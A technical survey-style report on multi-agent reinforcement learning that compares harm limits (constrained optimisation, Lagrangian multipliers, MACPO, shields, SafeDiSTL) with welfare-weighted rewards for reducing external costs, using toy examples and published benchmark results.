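# Safety limits and welfare rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: experiments on external costs

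## What is an external cost in a multi-agent learning experiment, and what two remedies are tested?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through rewards. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward; then the state changes and the cycle repeats. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, once per step. The expected sum of these discounted rewards is the agent's return. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment at the same time. Each agent's actions change the conditions the others face and may also affect people who take no part in the training. When an action benefits the agent but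 harms someone else, a reward that counts only the agent's own benefit does not train it to avoid that action.

Researchers have tried two main remedies for external costs. One caps the harm a policy may cause, and the other adds the welfare of others to the reward. Defining either one exactly requires a little game theory.

The standard model is the Markov game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a version with n players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after all the players act. Each player has its own reward function, which depends on the state and everyone's actions, and learns independently to maximise its own return. Players often see only part of the state. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) points out that one-shot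 textbook games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, are the special case with a single state and full visibility.

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent may gain by defecting, although all prefer that everyone cooperates. The precise definition usually relies on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a dilemma as a case where individually rational play leaves the players with less than they would get by cooperating. When the game runs over time, selfish actions bring immediate rewards, while their harm to the group builds up later. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides such games into public goods dilemmas, where somebody has to contribute, and commons dilemmas, where everybody has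 to hold back.

### Costs inside the group and costs outside it

An external cost, or "negative externality" in economics, is harm that an agent's action does to others and that its own reward does not include. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give pollution, overfishing and traffic as the classic examples and stress harm to those who are not party to the decision. This emphasis matters because the harm in a learning experiment can occur in two quite different places.

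An external cost can fall on the other agents being trained. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which agents collect apples, which grow back faster where more of them remain nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, nothing regrows there until the game resets. The agent that picks an apple keeps the whole reward, but the lost regrowth hurts everyone. The agents harmed can at least respond, because the game includes a beam that removes another player for 25 steps. They learned to use it on one another when apples ran short.

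The harm can also fall on an outsider, meaning anyone affected by the trained agents who is not one of them. Outsiders can act even when they cannot learn. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), simulated human drivers choose routes every day but stop learning once the autonomous vehicles arrive, so they cannot adapt to what the vehicles learn. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) likewise trains one agent among others that follow fixed policies. The distinction between trained agents and outsiders is less sharp in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), where the human drivers stop learning for 3,000 simulated days and then learn again for 2,000 more.

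A formal measure of externality can overlook outsiders even when the definition covers them. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, define an externality as any effect of an agent's actions on others that individual rewards do not reflect, which is broad enough to include a bystander. But they take social welfare to be the sum of the players' own rewards, and measure an agent's externality as the shortfall from the best attainable sum. A party with no reward function in the game adds nothing to that sum, so what happens to it does not change the measured externality.

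### The two remedies

Suppose R is an agent's own expected return and C is the expected total of some harm, scored step by step much as rewards are. The first remedy is then:

maximise R subject to C ≤ d

where d is the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat this as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. They distinguish it from the stricter demand that harm stay under a threshold at every single step, which is much harder for a learning agent to meet. A limit on the expectation tolerates a bad episode so long as good ones offset it.

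With several agents, the designer must also choose whether each agent has its own limit or the team shares one. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give all agents one shared reward but give each agent its own harm scores and limits. They recognise that the agents still depend on one another, since two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction may both be acting safely when considered separately and still collide. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use a single budget d for the whole team. That fits cases such as three robots carrying one load, where a collision counts against the group rather than any one robot. But it creates a credit assignment problem, because the shared score measures how badly the team did without identifying whose action was responsible.

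The second remedy changes the objective:

maximise Rᵢ + Σ wⱼRⱼ

Here Rᵢ is agent i's own return, the sum covers the other parties the designer chooses to count, and wⱼ is the welfare weight on party j. The weights may be fixed or, in some designs, result from agents trading shares of their rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call their version "caring coefficients", which range from values that make the agent oblivious to everyone else to values that make it ignore its own reward.

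Psarou and colleagues write the reward of vehicle i as −eᵢ − βmᵢ, where eᵢ is its own travel time and mᵢ is the total time it adds to everyone else's travel. To find mᵢ, they rerun the simulated day without vehicle i, keep all the other routes the same, and add up the differences in the other vehicles' travel times. This penalty is nearly equivalent to a welfare weight. Because the other routes are fixed, the travel times in the rerun do not depend on which route vehicle i took, so subtracting them shifts the reward without changing which route is best. The subtraction improves credit assignment because it removes congestion that vehicle i did not contribute to.

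Whose payoffs the sum includes matters at least as much as the size of the weights. A selfish reward counts only the agent's own payoff. A team reward is the sum or average of the trained agents' payoffs and excludes outsiders. An inclusive reward also counts outsiders. Akman and colleagues cover all three with one formula that weights a vehicle's own travel time, its group's average, the other group's average and everyone's average. Their "collaborative" setting (half own time, half the vehicles' average) leans towards a team reward, and their "social" setting (half own time, half everyone's average) is inclusive.

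Papers name rewards inconsistently. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024) calls a fleet "selfish" if it minimises the collective travel time of its own vehicles, which this report calls a team reward. It uses "altruistic" to refer only to human drivers' travel time, whereas Akman and colleagues use the word to refer to everyone's travel time.

Averaging also reduces the weight of each other driver's delay. If the "social" average ran over all 1,200 drivers in the simulation, a minute lost by one other driver would count about one twelve-hundredth as much as a minute lost by the vehicle itself. Akman and colleagues average only over traffic close to the vehicle's own departure time, so the true figure is larger, but probably still small. Psarou and colleagues instead multiply a sum by β, so at β = 1 another driver's minute counts exactly as much as the vehicle's own. Two rewards described as including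 everybody can therefore differ by orders of magnitude in the weight they give to other drivers.

### Two agents and a bystander

An invented example shows how the designs differ. Two agents each choose between a clean action, which gives the actor a reward of 5, and a dirty one, which gives the actor 8. Each dirty action imposes an external cost of 1 on the other agent and 4 on a bystander.

| Actions | Agents' payoffs | Agents' total | Harm to bystander | Total with bystander at full weight |
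|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 7 and 7 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| One dirty | 8 and 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Both clean | 5 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Going dirty adds 3 to an agent's own payoff whatever the other agent does, so agents with a selfish reward both go dirty. A team reward subtracts the 1 that the other agent loses, but this still leaves a gain of 2, so both agents still go dirty.

The two agents are not in a social dilemma, because each gets 7 when both are dirty and only 5 when both are clean. However well they cooperate, the bystander is no better off. If a dirty action had reduced the other agent's reward by more than 3, the pair would have faced a dilemma. A team reward would then have led both to choose the clean action, and the bystander would have benefited by coincidence.

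An inclusive reward with weight w on the bystander makes each dirty action worth 2 − 4w to the group. Both agents therefore choose the dirty action when w is below 1/2, and neither does when w is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all three rows total 10. Full weight reverses the team reward's ranking of the rows. No weight makes the middle row the single best. Because the harms add up, any weight that justifies one dirty action also justifies the second.

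If a limit caps the bystander's harm at 4, the pair does best with the middle row, where one action is dirty and the total is 12. One agent then gets 8 and the other 4, but the limit doesn't determine which. The agents could average 6 each by taking turns or by tossing a coin that both can see. They could also randomise separately, each going dirty half the time. This also gives them an average of 6 each, and the expected harm is 4, so it meets a limit on expected harm. But in a quarter of all rounds both go dirty and the bystander suffers a harm of 8. More generally, Kushwaha and colleagues report the classical result that the best policy under a limit on expected harm may have to randomise.

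Total harm also depends on whether the limit is joint. If each agent has a separate limit of 4 on the harm from its own actions, both may choose the dirty action every time, for a total harm of 8. Separate limits of 2 on expected harm bring the expected total back to 4, with each agent choosing the dirty action half the time.

The two remedies, a limit on harm and a welfare weight in the reward, are closely related. Training under a limit usually subtracts a multiple of the harm from the reward, and the multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it. In the example, with a team reward, the dirty action stops being worthwhile when the multiplier reaches 1/2 per unit of harm, the same weight at which the best action changed under the inclusive reward. Economists call the pair a cap and a tax, which Ng and colleagues present as the two main ways of making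 a polluter face the cost. A designer who sets a limit fixes the amount of harm and leaves training to find the multiplier, while one who sets a welfare weight fixes the multiplier and accepts whatever harm results. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore object that fixed weights need tuning and do not guarantee that harm stays below a particular level. A limit, however, gives the agents no reason to reduce harm below d, which is 4 units in the example.

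### What the experiments measure

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, and they score their apple game in several ways. Total welfare, which they call efficiency, is the sum of all agents' rewards per time step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. They also track sustainability, the average time at which rewards arrive, and peace, which falls as agents temporarily remove one another from play. These scores can move in opposite directions. Late in training, efficiency and sustainability recovered while peace declined, because the removed agents were not picking apples.

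All of these scores describe only the trained agents. In the two-agent example, equality is a perfect 1 when both agents go dirty and about 0.83 when only one does, so the outcome that scores best on both efficiency and equality is the one that hurts the bystander most. Harm to outsiders therefore needs its own measure and a baseline for comparison. Psarou and colleagues report human drivers' travel times separately from those of the autonomous vehicles and the whole system, and compare the human drivers' times with those from before any autonomous vehicles were on the road.

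The natural way to measure compliance with a safety limit is to count how often the policy breaks it. Zheng and colleagues report the share of test episodes with no violation, and the share in which the agents both finish the task and stay within the limit. The second measure excludes episodes in which the agents stay safe by getting nothing done, as well as those in which they finish the task but break the limit. When three agents pushed a package past one obstacle, a method trained on reward alone reached the goal in 75.7% of episodes, but it did so without touching the obstacle in only 8.8%.

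Finally, the same code can produce a noticeably different policy when trained with a different random seed, so experimenters repeat the training and report the spread. Akman and colleagues ran each case only three times. Zheng and colleagues used six seeds. With two obstacles in the package's way, their own method finished safely in 16.2% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across seeds.

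## How are learning agents kept within a limit on harm?

Training agents under a limit on harm requires measuring the harm separately from the reward. The usual model is the constrained Markov game, in which every step produces a reward and one or more measures of harm, called cost signals. The expected total of each cost signal must not exceed a set limit.

Gu and colleagues, whose two algorithms from 2021 remain common baselines, write the agents' shared reward as R(s, a), where s is the state and a lists everyone's actions. Agent i's cost signal Cⁱ(s, aⁱ) depends only on the state and its own action, and its budget dⁱ requires that

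E[Σₜ γᵗ Cⁱ(sₜ, aₜⁱ)] ≤ dⁱ

Other agents can still raise agent i's costs, but only by changing the states it encounters later. Gu and colleagues defend this with the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may not endanger any pedestrian at that moment, but the disrupted traffic can soon lead them to do so.

Under this definition, a cost signal can measure harm to a bystander who has no reward and takes no actions, so the model suits external costs well. In the earlier example of two agents choosing between clean and dirty actions, each agent's signal would be 4 when it chooses the dirty action and 0 otherwise. This works because the harms add up. If the bystander suffered only when both agents chose the dirty action in the same round, no signal that depends on only one agent's action could measure the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues raise the same difficulty about collisions,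 and their more general definition lets each cost depend on every agent's actions. A team can also share one global cost that counts a violation by any agent. One possible answer to the resulting credit assignment problem is to assign each agent a cost for the extra risk it adds, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

A limit's effect also depends on how harm is totalled. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes limits on a discounted sum, on an average per step, and on the probability that the total stays under a threshold. With γ = 0.99, a discounted sum counts harm 100 steps ahead at 37% of its full value, so agents can meet the limit partly by postponing harm. In the two-agent example, separate coin tosses push harm above 4 in a quarter of rounds. They would satisfy a probabilistic limit that requires harm to stay at or below 4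 with probability at least 0.75, but not one that requires a probability of at least 0.9.

### A price that rises and falls

The simpler of the two 2021 algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian, puts a price on harm and adjusts it during training. With R for expected reward, C for expected harm and d for the limit, it looks for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of R − λ(C − d)

where λ is the multiplier. If a policy breaks the limit, C − d is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression as low as one likes. If the policy respects the limit, the lowest value comes from λ = 0, or from any λ when the limit is exactly met, and only R remains. The best score therefore belongs to the best policy within the limit.

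In each round of training, the agents act with their current policies while the program records rewards and harm. Neural networks then estimate two advantages for each action. The reward advantage A is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and the harm advantage A_c is the same comparison for harm. The algorithm combines them into the score A − λA_c, where λ is the weight on harm, and makes actions with a positive score more likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a small fraction of its old value in one round.

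The agents update one after another in random order. After each update, the algorithm reweights the reward advantages by the ratio of the agent's new action probabilities to its old ones, so that the next agent learns against its predecessors' new behaviour. The multiplier moves too. In the standard form that Kushwaha and colleagues give, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d))

with β as the step size.

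The two-agent example shows what this rule does. Suppose each agent has a selfish reward, the limit on the bystander's total harm is 4, and both agents face the same price λ. Going dirty gains an agent 3 and costs it 4λ, a net gain of 3 − 4λ, so both agents switch to the clean action at λ = 0.75. (With a team reward the switch came at 0.5, because that reward already counts the 1 that the other agent loses.)

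Suppose λ starts at 0 and β is 0.05. Both agents go dirty, the harm is 8, and λ rises by 0.2 per round until it reaches 0.8. Both agents then go clean, the harm drops to 0, and λ falls back to 0.6, at which point both go dirty again. The harm keeps alternating between 8 and 0 until training stops. It averages 4, which is the limit, but the final policy either exceeds the limit by 4 units or earns less reward than the limit allows.

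The agents would meet this limit exactly if one went dirty while the other stayed clean, or, on average, if each went dirty half the time. At λ = 0.75 they are indifferent between the two actions, so the price gives them no reason to go dirty half the time rather than a tenth of the time. Any other price pushes both agents the same way, because they have the same payoffs and face the same price. Neural-network policies start out random and change gradually, which should soften the swings between both agents going dirty and both staying clean. Separate budgets of 2, each with its own multiplier, can also help, though somewhat by accident. If one multiplier starts a step ahead of the other, the agents end up taking turns going dirty, and the bystander suffers 4 in every round.

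Kushwaha and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a single agent and under mild conditions, the right multiplier recovers the value of the best policy within the limit. This result can fail when several agents learn separately. Even for one agent, the method does not guarantee that policies stay within the limit during training. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent can exceed the limit while it rises, and starting it too high slows learning. In the pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent's multiplier restarts from zero in every training round. Gu and colleagues used five gradient steps per round and acknowledge that, early in training, this can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly.

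### Small steps inside a safe region

The second 2021 algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It extends Constrained Policy Optimization, a single-agent method from 2017. Data gathered under the old policy predict a new policy's effects well only if the two policies are similar, so MACPO confines each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy. It measures the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

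The method depends on an upper bound for agent i's harm after everyone has updated:

new harm ≤ old harm + predicted change from agent i's own update + ν × (total distance moved by all agents)

The last term accounts for any effect the agents' policy changes might have on the states that agent i meets. It depends on how far the policies move, not the direction, so the agents can share an allowance for movement. They update in random order. The first agent considers only policies that keep its own bound within its limit and leave every other agent's bound intact. From these, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward minus a penalty for distance. The next agent does the same with the remaining allowance.

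Gu and colleagues prove that under this procedure the shared reward never falls and every limit holds after every round. The proof requires a safe starting policy, exact advantages for every state and action, and very small steps. The factor ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest harm advantage, or 39,600 times that advantage at γ = 0.99. If an agent has one unit of slack and its largest harm advantage is 1, the agents may move a combined KL distance of about 0.000025. If an agent is exactly at its limit, the agents that update before it cannot change their policies at all.

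The neural-network version relaxes most of this. It limits the average KL divergence over sampled states, because checking every state is impractical. It treats reward and harm as linear functions of the network's parameters and estimates the advantages from data. Then it shortens the proposed step until the sampled reward improves and the sampled harm stays within the limit. If the resulting policy is still unsafe, a recovery step lowers the harm and ignores the reward.

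Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations can produce a policy that exceeds the limit. For the single-agent method, Kushwaha and colleagues give a worst-case overshoot of √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the new policy's largest expected harm advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1,400ε. This bound is too loose to be very reassuring, although actual violations may be far smaller.

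### What the robot tests measure

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents. In one task, several agents move a many-legged robot down a corridor 9 metres wide, and the cost signal is 1 whenever the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. Across five random seeds, both algorithms started from unsafe policies and quickly brought the cost to zero or nearly zero, while three unconstrained methods kept exceeding the limits. Limiting the cost reduced the reward, and neither algorithm earned more than HAPPO, the best of the unconstrained methods, on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, but MACPO lowered the cost more steadily.

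Most benchmarks in this field test whether an algorithm can keep a quantity below a threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues describe multi-robot simulations with limits on torque or collisions, and other suites score time spent in unsafe states. These benchmarks are much less informative about external costs, because the "agents" are often joints of one machine and the harm falls on that machine. A robot that topples also stops making progress, so avoiding a fall usually helps the agents earn reward too, but they get no such benefit from avoiding harm to a bystander.

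Later methods have mostly addressed scale and coordination. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a 2024 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues in which each agent considers only the agents within a few links of it in a communication network, so no agent needs to observe the whole system. They also describe Zheng and Gu's 2025 method for driving, in which one vehicle plans as a leader and anticipates how the other will respond.

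### Shields

A shield acts on the choice of action itself. Some shields block any action that a model predicts to be unsafe, or replace it with the nearest safe one. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a softer kind. The designer writes rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, and the rules give each action a probability of being safe. The shield then adjusts the agent's policy:

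new probability of an action = old probability × the action's probability of being safe ÷ the policy's overall probability of being safe

Suppose the rules give the dirty action a 0.5 chance of being safe and the clean action a chance of 1. An agent that would choose the dirty action 80% of the time without the shield chooses it 67% of the time with it. But if training pushes the underlying policy to 99% dirty, the shielded agent still chooses the dirty action 98% of the time. A soft shield therefore does not cap harm by itself, although the training objective includes a safety penalty that discourages this drift. If the rules give the dirty action no chance of being safe, the agent never takes it.

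Chatterji and Acar prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe, by the shield's rules, as the same policy without the shield. This guarantee holds in expectation, so an unsafe step is still possible. Their idea of safety covers any behaviour the designer wants, including social norms and particular equilibria, and their main experiments use shields to promote cooperation.

One experiment is a public goods game in which two players each hold 2 coins and choose whether to keep or invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor that varies from round to round and splits the result equally. With a factor of 1.5, the players end up with 3 coins each if both invest and 2 each if both keep, but a player who keeps while the other invests ends up with 3.5. The shield tracks the average factor and treats keeping as unsafe when that average exceeds 1, most strongly in rounds where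 the current factor is typical.

When the average factor was between 1 and 2, shielded agents cooperated more steadily than unshielded ones, and their rewards varied less. When the average was 0.5, shielded agents correctly learned to keep their coins, but they earned slightly less than unshielded agents, which took advantage of the occasional round with a high factor.

The stag hunt is a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does worse than one who hunts hare, so hare is the cautious choice. In the one-shot version, unshielded agents settled on hare and earned 2 per round. A shield that declared hare unsafe raised this to 5, the maximum, but it left the agents only one permitted action, so they had nothing to learn.

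A harder version, the Markov Stag-Hunt, puts two agents on a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants for 200 steps. A joint catch earns each hunter 10, a solo attempt costs 2, and a plant is worth 2. Chatterji and Acar compared two shields. The weak one applies when both agents are next to the stag, and makes it unsafe for them not to attack. The strong one also makes it unsafe for an agent not to approach a distant stag, or not to wait beside it until the partner arrives. These are averages over the last 50 training episodes, from five random seeds:

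| Per episode | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught (counted once per hunter) | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Plants harvested | 18.74 | 18.73 | 11.33 |
| Reward per agent | 13.71 | 68.48 | 386.86 |

Agents with the strong shield earned more than five times the reward of agents with the weak shield. But the strong shield's rules (approach, wait, attack together) nearly spell out a winning strategy, and its sensors give each agent the direction of the stag. The experiment shows that agents can follow such rules while they learn, but it is weaker evidence that they learned to cooperate. The weak shield is a more informative test because the agents still had to find their own way to the stag. They made far more catches with it than with no shield, but also had more failed solo hunts.

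The safety scores don't distinguish the two shields. They averaged 0.96 for the weak shield and 0.95 for the strong one, because each score measures compliance with that shield's own rules. With a shield meant to protect a bystander, an agent could likewise score perfectly and still cause a harm that the designer overlooked. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that their method relies on safety knowledge from experts, which is easy to supply in a small game and much harder in a changing environment. Shielding only some of the agents also raises the question of free-riding.

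### Limits that must hold in every state

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require safety at every step instead of limiting average harm. They define a safety margin h(x) for each state x, which the agents must keep at or above zero.

This requirement can become impossible to meet before it is broken. A car heading for a wall too fast to brake has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The agents therefore have to stay among the states from which they can remain safe forever, which control theorists call a controlled invariant set. To find these states, the method gives each state a safety value, which is the lowest discounted margin the system will ever reach from there under a given policy. If that value is zero or more, the policy keeps the system safe from then on.

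Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy is trained to raise the safety value regardless of reward, which enlarges the known safe set. The task policy is trained to increase reward inside that set, using only actions that keep the system there. Outside the set, it uses the same actions as the safety policy. Agents update one at a time, so four agents with ten actions each compare 40 options in a given state, instead of the 10,000 in a joint search.

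The method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the shared objective on its own without breaking the shared limit. Suppose the bystander's harm in the two-agent example may never exceed 4 in any round, and training with a team reward begins with both agents clean. The first agent to update goes dirty, which raises the team's total from 10 to 12. The second agent then cannot go dirty without breaking the limit. Independent coin tosses, which satisfied the limit on average harm, can also break this one. The order of updates determines which agent gets 8 and which gets 4. The team reward is the same either way, but the order would matter a great deal if the agents had different owners.

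Such an equilibrium need not be the best outcome. In the stag hunt, it is also an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare, since neither gains by switching to stag alone. Similarly, the safe set that the agents find may be smaller than the largest one possible, because enlarging it might require two agents to change together.

Li and Azizan prove convergence for games with finitely many states and actions and exact calculations. Their neural network version, Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC), cannot list the safe actions in a continuous space, so it uses a learned multiplier to penalize predicted violations instead. They acknowledge that this loses the strict guarantee. The safety requirement is stricter than in earlier methods, but MADAC still enforces it through a learned penalty.

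MADAC was tested on three simulated robots, each with its joints divided between agents in two ways. In some of these tasks, reward and safety conflict directly because the reward grows with speed and the limit caps speed. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few or fewer violations. On the four-legged robot, it roughly matched the reward of a strong method that had no safety limits.

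In Li and Azizan's tests, MACPO did worst of the three safe methods, although it has the strongest theoretical guarantee for every round of training. It struggled to reach zero violations even on the simplest robot, whereas Gu and colleagues had reported that it reliably reduced costs. The two studies used different tasks, and Li and Azizan ran MACPO with settings from its published code, so some of the difference in results may come from tuning.

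## Do the limits hold when several agents learn at once?

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues added another comparison of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, on tasks where a single limit covers a whole team. They also ran MAPPO, which trains on reward alone, and their own method, SafeDiSTL.

The transport task is the package-pushing test mentioned earlier, in which three agents must keep the package 2 centimetres clear of every obstacle. These are the averages over six random seeds with one obstacle in the way:

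| Method | Return | Goal reached | Limit kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 49.3 | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Return is the total task reward per episode, including rewards for moving the package closer to the goal. "Limit kept" is the share of test episodes with no violation at any step.

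MACPO's zeros mean that its agents never reached the goal, not that they did no harm. They broke the limit in 91% of episodes, about as often as agents trained with no limit, and earned 63% less return than MAPPO's agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 79% of MAPPO's return and stayed within the limit in a third of episodes, but its agents rarely finished the task in those episodes. SafeDiSTL did much better, although its return, 94% of MAPPO's, overstates how well it did the task. Its agents reached the goal in 42% of episodes, compared with 76% for MAPPO.

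The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage in two ways. First, training capped the average violation, but an episode failed the test if it had any violation, so a policy could meet its training limit and still fail often. Li and Azizan make a similar objection to limits on expected harm in general. Second, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each agent, while MAPPO and SafeDiSTL trained one network on the experience of all three agents.

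SafeDiSTL's advantage shrank as the task got harder. With three obstacles, its agents stayed within the limit less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian's (17.4% of episodes versus 21.2%) but finished safely more often (3.5% versus 2.2%).

In a navigation task, four agents had to pass through two staggered gaps without losing radio contact. MAPPO's agents stayed in contact in 0.9% of episodes, MACPO's in 31%, SafeDiSTL's in 55% and MAPPO-Lagrangian's in 57%. SafeDiSTL's agents also reached the goal more often than MAPPO's (72% against 51%). Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the limit, because agents that stay close together bump into fewer obstacles.

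The limits held best in a traffic simulation that resembles a commons. Six outer regions send vehicles through a shared core, and each region's agent decides how quickly to let its vehicles in. The limit is about 8,786 vehicles in the core, the point at which traffic there has almost stopped. All three constrained methods cut the time above this limit to less than 1% of MAPPO's. But compared with MAPPO, SafeDiSTL completed only 71.4% as many trips, MACPO 47.6% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5%.

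Delay also moved from the core to the outer regions, which the limit did not cover. The time vehicles spent in the core fell by about 90%, but the time they spent in the whole network rose by 3% to 6%.

### How SafeDiSTL divides a joint limit

To address the credit assignment problem that a joint limit creates, SafeDiSTL starts with a rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. In the transport task, the rule is that the package must always stay clear of the obstacles, and an episode's cost is the size of its worst violation. Each step is assigned the amount by which its violation exceeds the previous worst, or zero if it doesn't. If the package is 1, 3, 2 and 4 millimetres too close to an obstacle in four successive steps, the steps' costs are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst violation of 4.

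SafeDiSTL then splits each charge among the agents. This requires a differentiable simulator, in which a program can calculate how a tiny change in any action would alter the rest of the episode. With N agents,

agent i's charge = N × Δc × zᵢ ÷ (z₁ + … + z_N)

where Δc is the increase in the worst violation and zᵢ measures how strongly agent i's action at that step affects the episode's safety margin. Suppose the worst violation grows by 0.3 and the three agents' sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1. Their charges are then 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.3. Each agent learns from its own charge, while the multiplier responds to the team's undivided cost.

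Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that zᵢ measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. An agent that was pulling the package clear can therefore be charged as much as one that was pushing it towards the obstacle.

SafeDiSTL divides the cost among agents by their influence. To isolate the effect of this division, other agents were trained with the cost split equally. With one obstacle, these agents kept the limit in about 75% of episodes, compared with 82% for SafeDiSTL. But they finished safely in only 0.2% or 5.6%, depending on how the program updated the multiplier. An equal split discourages all three agents from pushing, including those that should keep the package moving, so the team stalls. With three obstacles, agents under the equal split kept the limit in 62% to 71% of episodes, far more than SafeDiSTL's 17.4%, but almost never reached the goal. Dividing the cost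 by influence mainly helps agents finish the task, and in the harder layouts agents trained this way broke the limit more often.

In the traffic task, the equal split did about as well as SafeDiSTL's division. It completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO and also spent less than 1% as much time above the limit. The two divisions probably performed similarly because every admitted vehicle adds to the same count, so all the agents need to change in the same direction.

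The rule for updating the multiplier sometimes mattered more than how the cost was divided. When the traffic experiment with the equal split switched from fixed-size steps to Adam, a standard optimiser, the limit no longer had a visible effect. Completed trips and time above the limit both returned to MAPPO's level. In one version of the navigation task, the same switch cut the share of episodes within the limit from 90% to 12%, but it hardly changed compliance in the transport task with one obstacle. The failures probably occurred because Adam rescales its steps, so a large violation may raise the multiplier only slightly faster than a small one.

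*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that policies trained under safety limits were vulnerable to deliberate disturbance, so a policy that stays within its limit in ordinary tests may not be robust.

### Why one price can fail for several learners

Better tuning might fix some of these failures, but multiplier methods have another problem that tuning can't remove. It concerns the order of the two steps in the formula given earlier for MAPPO-Lagrangian, the maximum over policies and the minimum over the price λ. In that order, the result is P, the best reward available within the limit. Reversing the order gives

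D = min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of R − λ(C − d)

where R is again the expected reward and C − d the expected harm beyond the limit. To find D, a designer works out the best score at every price λ and takes the lowest of these scores. D is never less than P, and the difference between them is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, some price on harm recovers the value of the best policy within the limit.

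Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a single learner has no gap if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit. Their proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight. Reward and harm are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. An agent that can earn 10 with a harm of 8, or 4 with a harm of 0, can therefore also earn 7 with a harm of 4. As the limit loosens, the best reward rises along a curve that never bends upwards. A straight line can touch such a curve from above at any point, and the slope of that line is the right penalty per unit of harm. Neural networks that can approximate any policy closely enough leave only a small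 gap.

Several agents that randomise independently cannot always average two joint policies in this way. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, showed that this can create a gap. In a potential game, when only one agent changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. Teams with a shared reward are potential games, and so are many models of congestion.

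Their counterexample has two agents that share a reward and each choose once between a cautious and a bold action. Harm occurs only if both choose the bold action, and the limit on expected harm is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Reward | Expected harm | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| One cautious, one bold | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both bold | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Each independently bold 71% of the time | 3.09 | 0.5 | 3.09 |
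| Both follow one shared coin toss | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

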